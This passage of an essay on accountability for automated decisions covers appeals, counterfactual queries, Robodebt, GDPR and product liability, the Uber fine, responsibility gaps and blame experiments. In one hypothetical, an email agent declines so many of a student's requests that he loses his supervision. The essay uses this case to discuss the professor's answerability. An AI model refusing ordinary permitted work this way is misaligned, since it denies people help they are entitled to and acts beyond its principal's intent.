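| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an appeal almost equally as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake, and that an employer therefore can't make up for the lack of an appeal with a more accurate system.

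The result can be read in other ways, since the descriptions didn't mention how often a review succeeded, and people making eight quick choices may not have worked out how an error rate affects the usefulness of an appeal. It is also slightly worrying, because if people value an appeal regardless of what it corrects, a company could satisfy them with one that rarely changes anything.

The two experiments seem to disagree about human involvement, possibly because they gave humans different roles. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human involvement made the procedure seem fairer, but their bank employee only checked uncertain cases, whereas the humans in the hiring study made the final decision. The identity of the human may matter too. In a study with 223 participants, Yurrita et al. (2025) varied the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of its data. Only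 the profile affected how able and benevolent the decision-maker seemed.

People generally prefer human reviewers to automated ones, and Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) theorise in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that this is because people think a human is easier to influence. In their online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Yaojun needs a reviewer who is open to persuasion, because his argument rests on facts the model does not use. But such a reviewer could also favour articulate or well-connected people over those with a better case.

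Many people never reach a reviewer. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about platforms that remove posts. Of the 230 who had appealed, many had difficulties, such as a lack of instructions or no reply. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that another 245 chose not to appeal, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no response. Borrowers may be more persistent, since a refused mortgage matters more than a deleted post, but a low number of appeals is still poor evidence that a bank's decisions are right.

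### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote still see a use for counterfactual explanations in contesting decisions, but they propose that the person affected should choose the counterfactuals. She would change her data, see how the model responds, and repeat this a limited number of times. Behm could have tested whether his personality score, and then his race, had decided the outcome, instead of receiving a true but useless message that a doctorate would have got him the job. The company could also no longer select only harmless explanations.

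The loan applicant would need only one query. If she entered her real income, her real debt ratio of 20% and her three years in the job, the model would approve her. Since the bank refused her, she would know that it had used different figures. The applicant with two false entries could discover her problem in the same way, although no counterfactual that changed a single entry would reveal it.

But each answer reveals something about the model, and possibly about the people in its training data. The loan formula has four numbers, the base of 600 and the three weights. If the bank returned exact scores, anyone could work out all four from four well-chosen queries. Answers of "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less, but enough of them would still let someone reconstruct the formula closely. Researchers are developing counterfactual methods that protect privacy, but these work only if the number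 of queries is limited. A low limit protects the model but makes the person more likely to run out of queries before she finds the error.

A person contesting a decision also has to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which are relevant, while a doctor knows what to ask about. The two authors suggest giving people a summary of the features that matter most to the model and, like Vredenburgh, the help of a case worker, who could have told Behm to test the personality score first. If only a few queries were available, the person and the case worker would have to decide whether to test the most likely suspicions in order or spread their queries across different kinds of features.

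Case workers are probably the largest expense. Huang and Grote give no figures, but the cost depends heavily on how many people ask for help. Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 applications a year, one refused applicant in twenty contests the decision, and a case worker can handle four cases a day on 220 days a year. The bank's customers would then need about six case workers. If half of the refused applicants contested, they would need 57. Companies would also have to reveal more about models they regard as business secrets, and people who understand a model can adjust their data to suit it. Huang and Grote expect privileged applicants to find this easier, which could increase inequality over time.

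The paper does not settle how much of the burden of handling disputes is tolerable, and it acknowledges that other arrangements might work better. The burden would be lighter if banks first showed every applicant their record. That would remove many of the simplest disputes and leave case workers more time for people like Behm and Yaojun, whose files are accurate and don't show them what went wrong.

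## Redress: correction, compensation and sanctions

A successful appeal changes a decision but doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. If the bank reverses its refusal after three months, the loan applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Redress means putting right a wrong by correcting a record, paying compensation or providing some other remedy. Sanctions are separate, because a fine punishes the wrongdoer and the person wronged may get none of the money.

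Porter and colleagues criticise discussions of AI accountability that don't distinguish giving an explanation from being held responsible. Someone held morally responsible may face blame or a demand to apologise or make amends, while someone held legally responsible may have to pay compensation, obey a court order or accept punishment.

The person who explains what happened may not be the person held responsible for it, and more people usually owe an explanation than face the consequences. After an accident, an employee may have to give evidence in court even though only the employer owed the victim a legal duty. In the loan case, the vendor's engineer may be the best person to explain the score, but it would be odd to make her pay for the bureau's false record.

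Porter and colleagues worry that failing to separate the two could provide "a foil" for people who want to avoid the consequences. A bank could publish its documentation, answer every letter, and point to this openness when a customer asks for compensation. They don't give an example of a company doing this, and a company that explains nothing may escape even more easily. But they also argue that explanations won't get injured people the results they want as long as it is unclear how to hold people responsible for harm that involves AI, which would be a problem even if no one acted in bad faith.

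If explaining and being held responsible really are distinct, there should be cases of compensation without explanation and of explanation without compensation. Both exist.

### Compensation without reasons

Under strict liability, a person who causes an injury must pay for it even if they did nothing wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that the defendant's explanation of their actions is then irrelevant to liability. In American product liability law, for example, someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without asking how the manufacturer chose the design. The law makes manufacturers responsible for testing products because they have the money and expertise, and consumers presumably don't.

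Strict liability can also compensate people when nobody deserves blame. Porter and colleagues describe engineers who have good reasons for giving a car automatic emergency braking and install it carefully, but in rare cases the braking injures someone. Blaming the engineers morally would be unfair, but a strict liability rule could still make the manufacturer pay if the injured person proved what these rules usually require, such as a defect.

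Under strict liability, an injured person can get compensation without learning anyone's reasons, so she doesn't need the justification that is a large part of what answerability demands. She may still need an explanation of what caused her injury, because she usually has to show that the product caused it.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people it thought it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Vredenburgh cites it as a scheme that people could understand from general information. The system used no machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income evenly among the fortnights of the period under review and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight.

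Suppose a student earned 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, 13,000 in all, and then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would average her earnings to 500 dollars for every fortnight of the year. Since she had correctly reported no income in the second half, she would appear to have left 500 dollars unreported in each of those thirteen fortnights.

The recipient then had to explain the discrepancy herself. In effect, the government had given her a duty to explain that should have been its own. If she couldn't explain the discrepancy, the government declared that she owed a debt and could take the money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

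The sums come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and Beach's 2026 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The number of registered claimants comes from Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

| | Australian dollars | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government unlawfully claimed | At least 1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
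| Money it collected on those debts | About 751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, June 2021 | 112 million, including legal costs | About 394,000 |
| Compensation in the second settlement, June 2026 | 475 million | About 125,000 registered |

Some people who received letters may not have understood the averaging rule at first, and clearer letters would probably have helped some of them. But people with far more power did understand it. The government kept collecting debts even though government lawyers had expressed concern about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, and a tribunal that reviewed individual debts rejected it many times.

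It stopped in November 2019, the same month a group of recipients brought a class action on behalf of everyone in their position. During the case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging. It promised to cancel them and return the money, and according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, it paid most of the refunds in late 2020. The first settlement provided payments on top of the refunds, similar to the interest people could have earned on the money.

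A clear rule and a series of favourable rulings had not been enough to get people's money back. The recipients' law firm, Gordon Legal, took their case on a no-win, no-fee basis and agreed to pay any costs the court ordered against the recipients if they lost. The judge thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the case otherwise.

The government agreed to the second settlement after new evidence came out about what its officials had known. It did not admit liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Besides the compensation, it will pay up to 13.5 million dollars in legal costs and up to 60 million dollars for handling the claims. People from whom it collected money on an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars without proving any loss. Most others who qualify can get 1,000 dollars if they show that the debt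 harmed them.

People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment and may receive up to 50,000 dollars for a psychiatric illness. Services Australia expects these payments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*), so someone who received a false debt in 2016 may wait twelve years for full compensation. Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices. People close to them can claim under the settlement if the debt contributed to the death and the death made the claimant ill, but Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering the scheme had caused.

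### Damages for breaking data protection law

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by an infringement of the regulation. The harm can be financial or non-material, such as distress. In 2023 the CJEU ruled in a case against the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies. A man took offence at the party it had linked him with and sued for 1,000 euros. The court held that he had to prove an infringement, damage, and a causal link between the two, but that the damage didn't have to reach any particular level of seriousness.

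A controller avoids liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU has held that damages under Article 82 compensate for loss and do not punish, so a more serious infringement does not by itself increase the award.

The loan applicant can first have the bureau correct her debt ratio to 20%. The bureau must then tell the organisations that received the false figure about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The bank would then learn of the mistake, but this rule doesn't require it to reconsider her application.

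Suppose that after the refusal she borrowed 10,000 euros from another lender for a year, at 11% interest instead of the bank's 6%, and repaid it all at the end. She lost 500 euros, because she paid 1,100 euros in interest instead of 600. The infringement would be the bureau's failure to keep accurate data, though the bureau might reply that a lender had sent it the wrong figure and that it had taken every reasonable step to check. To prove causation, she could use the bank's statement that a ratio of 25% would have been enough.

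Other losses are harder to recover. If she gave up a plan to open a shop, she would have to show that the shop would have made money. If the bank corrected the mistake within a week and gave her the loan, she would have lost almost nothing. She could claim for distress, but would have to prove that too.

The infringement must also have caused the loss. Suppose the bureau's score counted as an automated decision, as in the SCHUFA case, and the bureau had no lawful ground for making it. That would infringe the GDPR, but a loan officer who saw a debt ratio of 40% might also have refused the applicant, so the lack of a human decision-maker may not have caused the refusal.

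The same difficulty arises if the bureau refuses to explain her score. Its silence came after the bank's refusal and can't have caused it. She could claim at most for losses the silence caused, such as extra months of high interest before she found the error. A court can also order the bureau to explain. As Rijo reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), an Austrian court did so in May 2025, giving a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information. Such an order enforces the right to explanation but doesn't compensate her for the loss. Platform workers have a more direct route, because the Platform Work Directive requires platforms either to correct decisions that infringe workers' rights or to compensate the workers.

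### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It covers products that first come onto the market or into use on or after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

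The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Suppose that the software in an insulin pump gives a patient ten times the proper dose. Proving what went wrong inside the software could be very difficult, so the directive helps her in several ways:

- If she sues and presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court can order it to present the evidence in an easily understandable form and can protect trade secrets.
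- If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also does so if she shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

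The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. If it fails, the patient can win without anyone explaining why the software chose that dose. The disclosure rules also give the manufacturer a strong reason to provide the evidence, because it is more likely to lose the case if it withholds it.

None of this would help the loan applicant, because her 500 euros of extra interest is a purely economic loss. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. According to its recitals, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

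She couldn't avoid this by calling the false debt ratio corrupted data, because the bureau uses its records professionally. The recitals also say that information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover a false figure that a bureau sells to a bank. And the vendor's model worked as designed. She would have to rely on claims under the GDPR and national law, which the directive leaves intact.

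In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the harms that product liability excludes. It would have applied to claims under national law against people whose fault had led an AI system to cause damage. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

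The withdrawal probably makes little difference to the loan applicant, because the error was in a record and she can prove her real debt ratio with ordinary documents. It matters more to the man whose score the vendor's model lowered because he was born abroad. The proposal could have made it easier for him to obtain evidence and link the vendor's fault to his low score. Without it, he depends on the GDPR, discrimination law and whatever help with proof his national courts allow.

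### The fine on Uber

A regulator can punish a company without any individual proving a loss. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had let software block drivers' accounts with no human involved, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR, and had told drivers too little about these decisions, contrary to Article 13.

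The authority found that the software blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Uber disputes this and denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision. According to the EDPB's summary, Uber has stopped the violations.

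The case began in 2020, when the French authority received a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Six years later, those drivers have official confirmation that Uber treated them unlawfully, subject to the appeal, and other drivers are better protected from automatic blocking. The fine goes to the Dutch state, so the French drivers get no money from it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Booth (2026) reports in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* that drivers have started a separate European class action over the system that sets their pay.

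A driver who sues over a blocked account could cite the authority's findings, but he would still have to prove his own loss. If he normally earned 150 euros a day and the software blocked him for two days, he might claim 300 euros. Uber could answer that he had cheated customers and that a human reviewer would have blocked him too. If Uber were right, it would still have blocked him without human review, so a fine can be justified even when some of the people affected have no claim to compensation.

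Fines are also useful when many people each lose too little to go to court. Whether they deter companies depends partly on whether companies end up paying them. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%. According to a May 2026 analysis it cites, regulators had announced GDPR fines worth 7.1 billion euros, but courts had annulled or were still reviewing nearly two-fifths of that amount. Uber is still contesting two earlier fines that arose from the same complaint.

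The smaller of those fines, 10 million euros in 2023, was for failing to inform drivers. The new fine of 825 million euros covers both poor information and automatic blocking, and the authority hasn't said how much of it is for each, so the gap between the two fines only suggests that the authority considers automatic blocking much more serious.

### When an explanation is the evidence

A defender of explanation can accept all of this but argue that people need evidence to win claims. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in many American civil cases, a defendant who can't give an innocent explanation has to concede the error.

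The second Robodebt settlement strongly supports the reply. The judge who approved the first settlement thought officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, then uncovered thousands of documents. They showed, for example, that the proposal put to cabinet avoided mentioning averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

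The recipients could now allege misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to know that an act is unlawful or to be recklessly indifferent to whether it is. No court decided whether the officials had committed this wrong, and Beach noted that it is hard to prove. Even so, the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars in compensation. The useful explanation was about what officials had known, which a letter explaining how the system had calculated one student's debt would not have included.

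Explanations are therefore most valuable when liability depends on what someone knew or intended, or when a claimant has to show which input changed a decision. The loan applicant needs one for the second reason, since the bank's 25% threshold connects the false record to her loss. The Dutch authority needed one less because it objected to the absence of a human, so it didn't have to establish why the software had suspected a particular driver.

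Even the right explanation is useful as evidence only if the law compensates that kind of harm and the person can afford to bring a claim. The Robodebt recipients relied on a law firm that risked its own money and, for the second settlement, on an investor that will receive 35 million dollars of the compensation. Few lawyers would take similar risks for one borrower who has lost 500 euros.

The defendant also shouldn't be free to choose what it explains. If the bank tells the loan applicant only that she needed twelve years in her job, she has a true explanation but no evidence against the bureau. Court-ordered disclosure is more reliable, particularly when withholding evidence counts against the defendant. But under the Product Liability Directive, people can demand it only after they have sued and shown that their claim is plausible. The right to explanation is useful earlier, because the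 applicant can ask the bureau about her score for free before deciding whether to risk a lawsuit.

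## Responsibility: who is to blame and who must pay

Before the loan applicant can claim compensation, she has to know whom to claim it from, and an explanation of her score may not help. "A debt ratio of 40% led to the refusal" accurately describes how the output depended on an input, but it doesn't identify any person or company. She still has to find out who recorded the figure, who should have checked it, and who decided that checking was unnecessary. Some philosophers think that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

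### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people normally divide responsibility for the things they use. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Responsibility requires control, and a person has control only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. A manufacturer transfers control to the operator by providing a manual that describes what the machine will do.

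Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, because the lift had changed its settings since it left the factory. It learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works and don't show that anyone built it badly. If people are responsible only for what they control, and nobody controlled the lift, nobody is responsible for the missed meeting. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. Society could close it by giving up such machines, but Matthias doesn't consider that realistic.

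An obvious reply is that somebody chose to install the lift. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats as a separate issue what critics consider the main one. Lima and colleagues report Johnson's argument that responsibility gaps come from deliberate human decisions, not the technology, since people can choose to build systems they understand and control. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about automated warfare, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance. Some makers of self-driving cars have promised to do this for accidents. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that people's intentions shape every layer of a machine learning system, so the question is whose intention is responsible for which aspect of the result.

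This reply is convincing, but it changes what people are responsible for. Matthias also describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a specialist. Its programmer has set it to err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer would be worse. The programmer is responsible for that choice and should be able to defend it. It would be harder to blame the programmer for one healthy patient's frightening diagnosis, since the choice was reasonable and any program would make some mistakes. People who deploy a system are responsible for taking a risk with it, but they aren't always to blame for the harm that follows.

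The loan case does not involve the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes. The vendor's model doesn't change while the bureau uses it, and it treated a debt ratio of 40% as the vendor intended. The mistake was an ordinary false record, yet the applicant may still find that no company accepts responsibility for it.

### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for harm to occur without anyone answering for it. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Nissenbaum and three co-authors updated them for machine learning (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, 2022).

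"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the harm. Machine learning adds more contributors. One group decides what the model should predict and collects the data, others choose and train the model, and others monitor it in use. They often start from a general-purpose model that many people at another company built. If that company never made clear what its model was suitable for, it may share the blame when somebody uses the model badly. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

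Work on language models is divided among even more parties. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the providers of a model from the integrators who build an application around it, the deployers who put it into use, and the overseers. Providers also update their models after release, so the system a regulator inspects may have changed a week later.

Only three companies matter in the loan case. Suppose each of them gives the applicant a full account of what it did:

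- The bureau received a report of her debts from a lender, which had listed them twice by mistake. It added up the entries and recorded a ratio of 40%.
- The vendor built a model that subtracts three points for every percentage point of debt ratio, as its documentation states. It never saw her file.
- The bank refuses everyone who scores below 620, and the bureau gave it a score of 575.

Each account is true and complete as a description of that company's part. Together they fully explain the refusal, but they don't establish who is to blame. Nissenbaum follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that blame requires both causing a harm and being at fault. The three accounts describe only the causes, and fault depends on what each company ought to have done. Perhaps the bureau should have looked for duplicate entries, or the bank should have asked the applicant to confirm the figures.

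The bureau has a legal duty to keep accurate data, and the bank has a duty to verify what it uses. These duties partly settle who is responsible, but it is much less clear what the vendor owes a borrower whose file it never saw. Once the duties are clear, the applicant can use the three accounts to see who failed to meet them.

She would also benefit from records of how the companies made their decisions. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) criticises the focus on explaining models because it burdens the people subject to decisions with understanding the models and diverts attention from the organisations that use them. As Lima and colleagues describe it, the paper instead proposes keeping records of the whole process, from the decision to commission a system to any later investigation. The bureau's records might show that a manager had considered a check for duplicates and rejected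 it as too expensive, which no explanation of the score would reveal.

### Bugs, scapegoats and disclaimers

Programmers have long treated bugs as inevitable, which makes it seem unfair to blame anyone for a particular one. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good statistical model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Among 1,000 patients it would misjudge about 60, and the developers could describe all of those errors as expected.

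They could also blame the computer. If the system meets its specification, the 6% error rate starts to look like a property of the machine, although people decided that 6% was good enough. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but intended nothing. Developers also usually shuffle the training data, and in research on tumour detection the order of the examples made a surprising difference to how well the model performed. A developer could therefore call a missed tumour bad luck when more testing might have prevented it.

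Ownership without liability is a business and legal arrangement in which software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products do. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews, similarly finds that companies use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to shift accountability to other companies, to users or to the AI system itself.

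A current American case shows how property claims can hide who is responsible. UnitedHealth, a health insurer, used a system called nH Predict and cut off payment for nursing and rehabilitation that patients' doctors considered necessary. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the system went live. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about how the system worked. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce internal policies, training materials, employees' performance records and documents on how its AI review board works.

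Most of these documents are about people. Performance records, for example, might show whether the company penalised employees who didn't follow the system's output. That would help establish who was to blame for the denials, and a patient couldn't learn it from even a perfect explanation of her own result.

These excuses work only as long as others accept them. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have dismissed discrimination by models as an inevitable bug. Instead they developed methods to reduce it and came to expect developers to use them. A developer who ignores the problem today has a much weaker excuse than one who ignored it twenty years ago.

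### Blame and compensation need different facts

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, separates two questions that people often merge: who is to blame when an AI system causes harm, and who must compensate the victim. It argues that they require different information and that answering one does not answer the other. A bureau employee who carelessly enters a false figure is to blame even if a colleague corrects it before anyone loses money. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if nobody did anything wrong.

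The ICML paper also investigates whether opaque models undermine our ability to hold people accountable in either sense. In the loan case, opacity would matter less than one might expect. To decide whether the bureau was to blame, a court would need facts about people that are not in the model, such as whether the staff knew about duplicate entries, what a check would have cost and whether anyone had complained. To decide who must compensate the applicant, the court would need to know what caused her loss, how large it was and who was legally liable for it. Running the model again with a ratio of 20% would show that the false figure changed the decision, even if nobody could follow the calculation.

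Opacity is a greater obstacle when the fault is in the model. If a black-box model gives someone a low score for reasons nobody can discover, it is hard to prove that the vendor should have foreseen the mistake. A court could still ask why the vendor sold a model whose mistakes it couldn't foresee. The vendor's test reports and emails would be better evidence on that point than the model's weights.

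### Can explanations shift blame?

Explanations may not identify the people responsible. Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations may also direct blame at the wrong target, and suggested two ways this could happen.

Explanations may shift blame to the system. We blame people partly for the reasons they acted on, so a system that appears to give reasons may look like something that deserves blame. It may also seem more capable and intentional than one that gives none. Explanations may also shift blame to the decision subject. Researchers often promote counterfactual explanations as a way to give people control. If the bank tells the applicant that a debt ratio of 25% would have been enough, it can seem that the result was up to her, although she has no control over the model or the bureau's records. A company that chooses which explanations to give could exploit both effects.

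The experiments that Lima and colleagues cite show that people blame machines. In one, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. In another, they blamed systems described as autonomous about as much as they blamed humans. Other studies found that people rely too much on algorithmic advice, partly because they trust the explanations too much. This evidence doesn't establish that adding an explanation increases the blame. Lima and colleagues inferred that effect largely from research on how people blame one another.

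Three of the four researchers then tested it (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, *Blaming Humans and Machines*, 2023). In their first study, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. Some participants read no explanation for the rejection. Others read that the system had cited Taylor's lack of experience or the fact that she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

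The explanation about experience did not change how much anyone was blamed. The sexist explanation increased the blame on the developer and the company, but not on the system. A second study, in which a hospital's system made a woman with heart attack symptoms wait eight hours, had broadly similar results. Across three studies with 1,153 participants, how much people blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

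These results count against the idea that explanations make people blame the system. They also suggest that an explanation can help direct blame at people when it reveals an obvious wrong. The idea that explanations shift blame to the decision subject remains untested, because the researchers didn't ask how much Taylor was to blame. They also used one-line reasons rather than counterfactuals telling her how she could have succeeded, which are the explanations most likely to shift blame to her.

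Later experiments confirm that people blame machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered an AI system more blameworthy than the person using it, and better able to foresee the outcome. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI and to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 36% assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then told all participants that the law cannot hold an AI system at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

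Three participants had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript, with 15% of the fault going to the system. Their second answers were quite different:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

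One participant gave the system's whole share to the deployer. Another divided it among the remaining parties in proportion to their existing shares, so the victim's share became 10 ÷ 85, or about 12%. A third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's. If the leak had cost the victim 100,000 dollars and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would have received 90,000 dollars under the first answer and 75,000 under the third.

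In 71 of the 97 answers where participants had blamed the system, they gave the deployer less than the system's full share. That test may be too strict, since someone who kept the proportions the same would fail it. Still, the victim, the user or both received more than their proportional share in 26 of 95 answers. Some participants may have changed their minds because they had to answer twice. The study also didn't vary whether the system gave an explanation, so it can't show that explanations cause such shifts. But it gives some support to Lima and colleagues' concern that victims can end up with blame first assigned to others.

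### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) attributes the problem to giving people responsibility without sufficient control. Cooper and colleagues describe companies that treat "the human user as scapegoat", and give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot.

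An employee at the applicant's bank could easily be in this position. Suppose she has to confirm each refusal within two minutes and can't see the documents behind the score. The bank can then say that a human reviewed the case and missed the mistake. An explanation could make her position worse. If her screen showed "main reason: debt ratio 40%", the bank could argue that it had given her the information she needed, although she had no way to tell that the figure was false.

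### Asking for reasons before blaming

The evidence so far makes explanations look like a poor way to find out who is responsible. Maximilian Kiener instead argues that being responsible means first of all owing an answer. In *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener 2024), answering means giving the reasons that justified one's actions, which a description of causes can't do.

Kiener holds that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, a lorry driver who drives carefully but, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child doesn't deserve blame. But it would be callous of him to treat the death as nothing to do with him, and the child's parents are entitled to ask how it happened and whether he had taken care. His answer may be very short, and sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology is enough.

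Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident doesn't reflect any poor judgement by the driver, who had no opportunity to respond to a danger he couldn't foresee. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that the driver did have an earlier opportunity, when he checked his brakes and chose his speed. The same is true of people who use AI agents. Suppose a professor uses an agent to handle her email, and over several weeks it declines so many requests from one student that he loses his supervision. She couldn't have watched every message, but she owes the student an answer because she chose the agent's instructions and could have reviewed its work.

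On this account, the professor must answer first, and she is open to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. She might justify what happened by showing that her instructions were sound and that the declined requests really were less urgent. Her excuse might be that she couldn't reasonably have noticed a gap in her instructions. This partly closes Matthias's gap, because someone owes an answer even when nobody had control at the moment of harm. Kiener thinks the practical difficulty is that too many people are answerable, not too few. Baum and colleagues add that each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as the number of people grows, since each owes a full answer.

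The demand for reasons would be useful in the loan case because the explanation of the score would be the same whether or not the bureau had a reasonable excuse. The bureau would have one if it replied that the duplicate entries had looked like two separate loans and had passed every sensible check, but not if it had ignored forty earlier complaints about the same lender. The bank employee would benefit too, because she could answer that she had two minutes and no access to the documents. Whoever designed her job would then be questioned next.

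For this to work, the applicant needs more than a right to an explanation of her score. Someone must be able to demand answers from the bureau and the vendor as well as the bank, or each company can refer her to the others. The companies' duties must be clear enough to tell what counts as a good answer. Someone outside the company, with access to records that could contradict its answer, must decide whether that answer fails. Otherwise the bureau could leave out the forty complaints. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the people affected need recognised standing and resources to challenge an answer, and that documented oversight can end up being only for show.

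Their account also covers only a single person supervising AI systems. They state that extending it to institutions, or to several parties who share oversight, would take further work. The loan case involves three companies, and each can answer only through its employees. If a customer service agent reads out a prepared apology, it isn't obvious that the bureau has answered, especially if the manager who rejected the check for duplicates never has to explain that decision. A law could require each company to name someone senior enough to have influenced such decisions.

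The bureau, the vendor and the bank might all explain themselves fully to the applicant and have good excuses, and she would still have lost 500 euros. Baum and colleagues leave open who must compensate people in her position. Legislators could decide this in advance, for example by making the bank pay her and letting it recover the money from the bureau or the vendor. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies that develop and deploy AI can negotiate how to share such risks in their contracts, but a borrower has no part in those negotiations.

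## Harms to groups and the question of who may demand an account

A bank could explain every refusal truthfully, compensate everyone it refused by mistake, and still treat one group of customers worse than another. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the bank writes to everyone it refuses, giving the main reason.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
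| Approved | 600 | 450 |
| Refused mainly because of debt | 250 | 330 |
| Refused mainly because of income | 150 | 220 |

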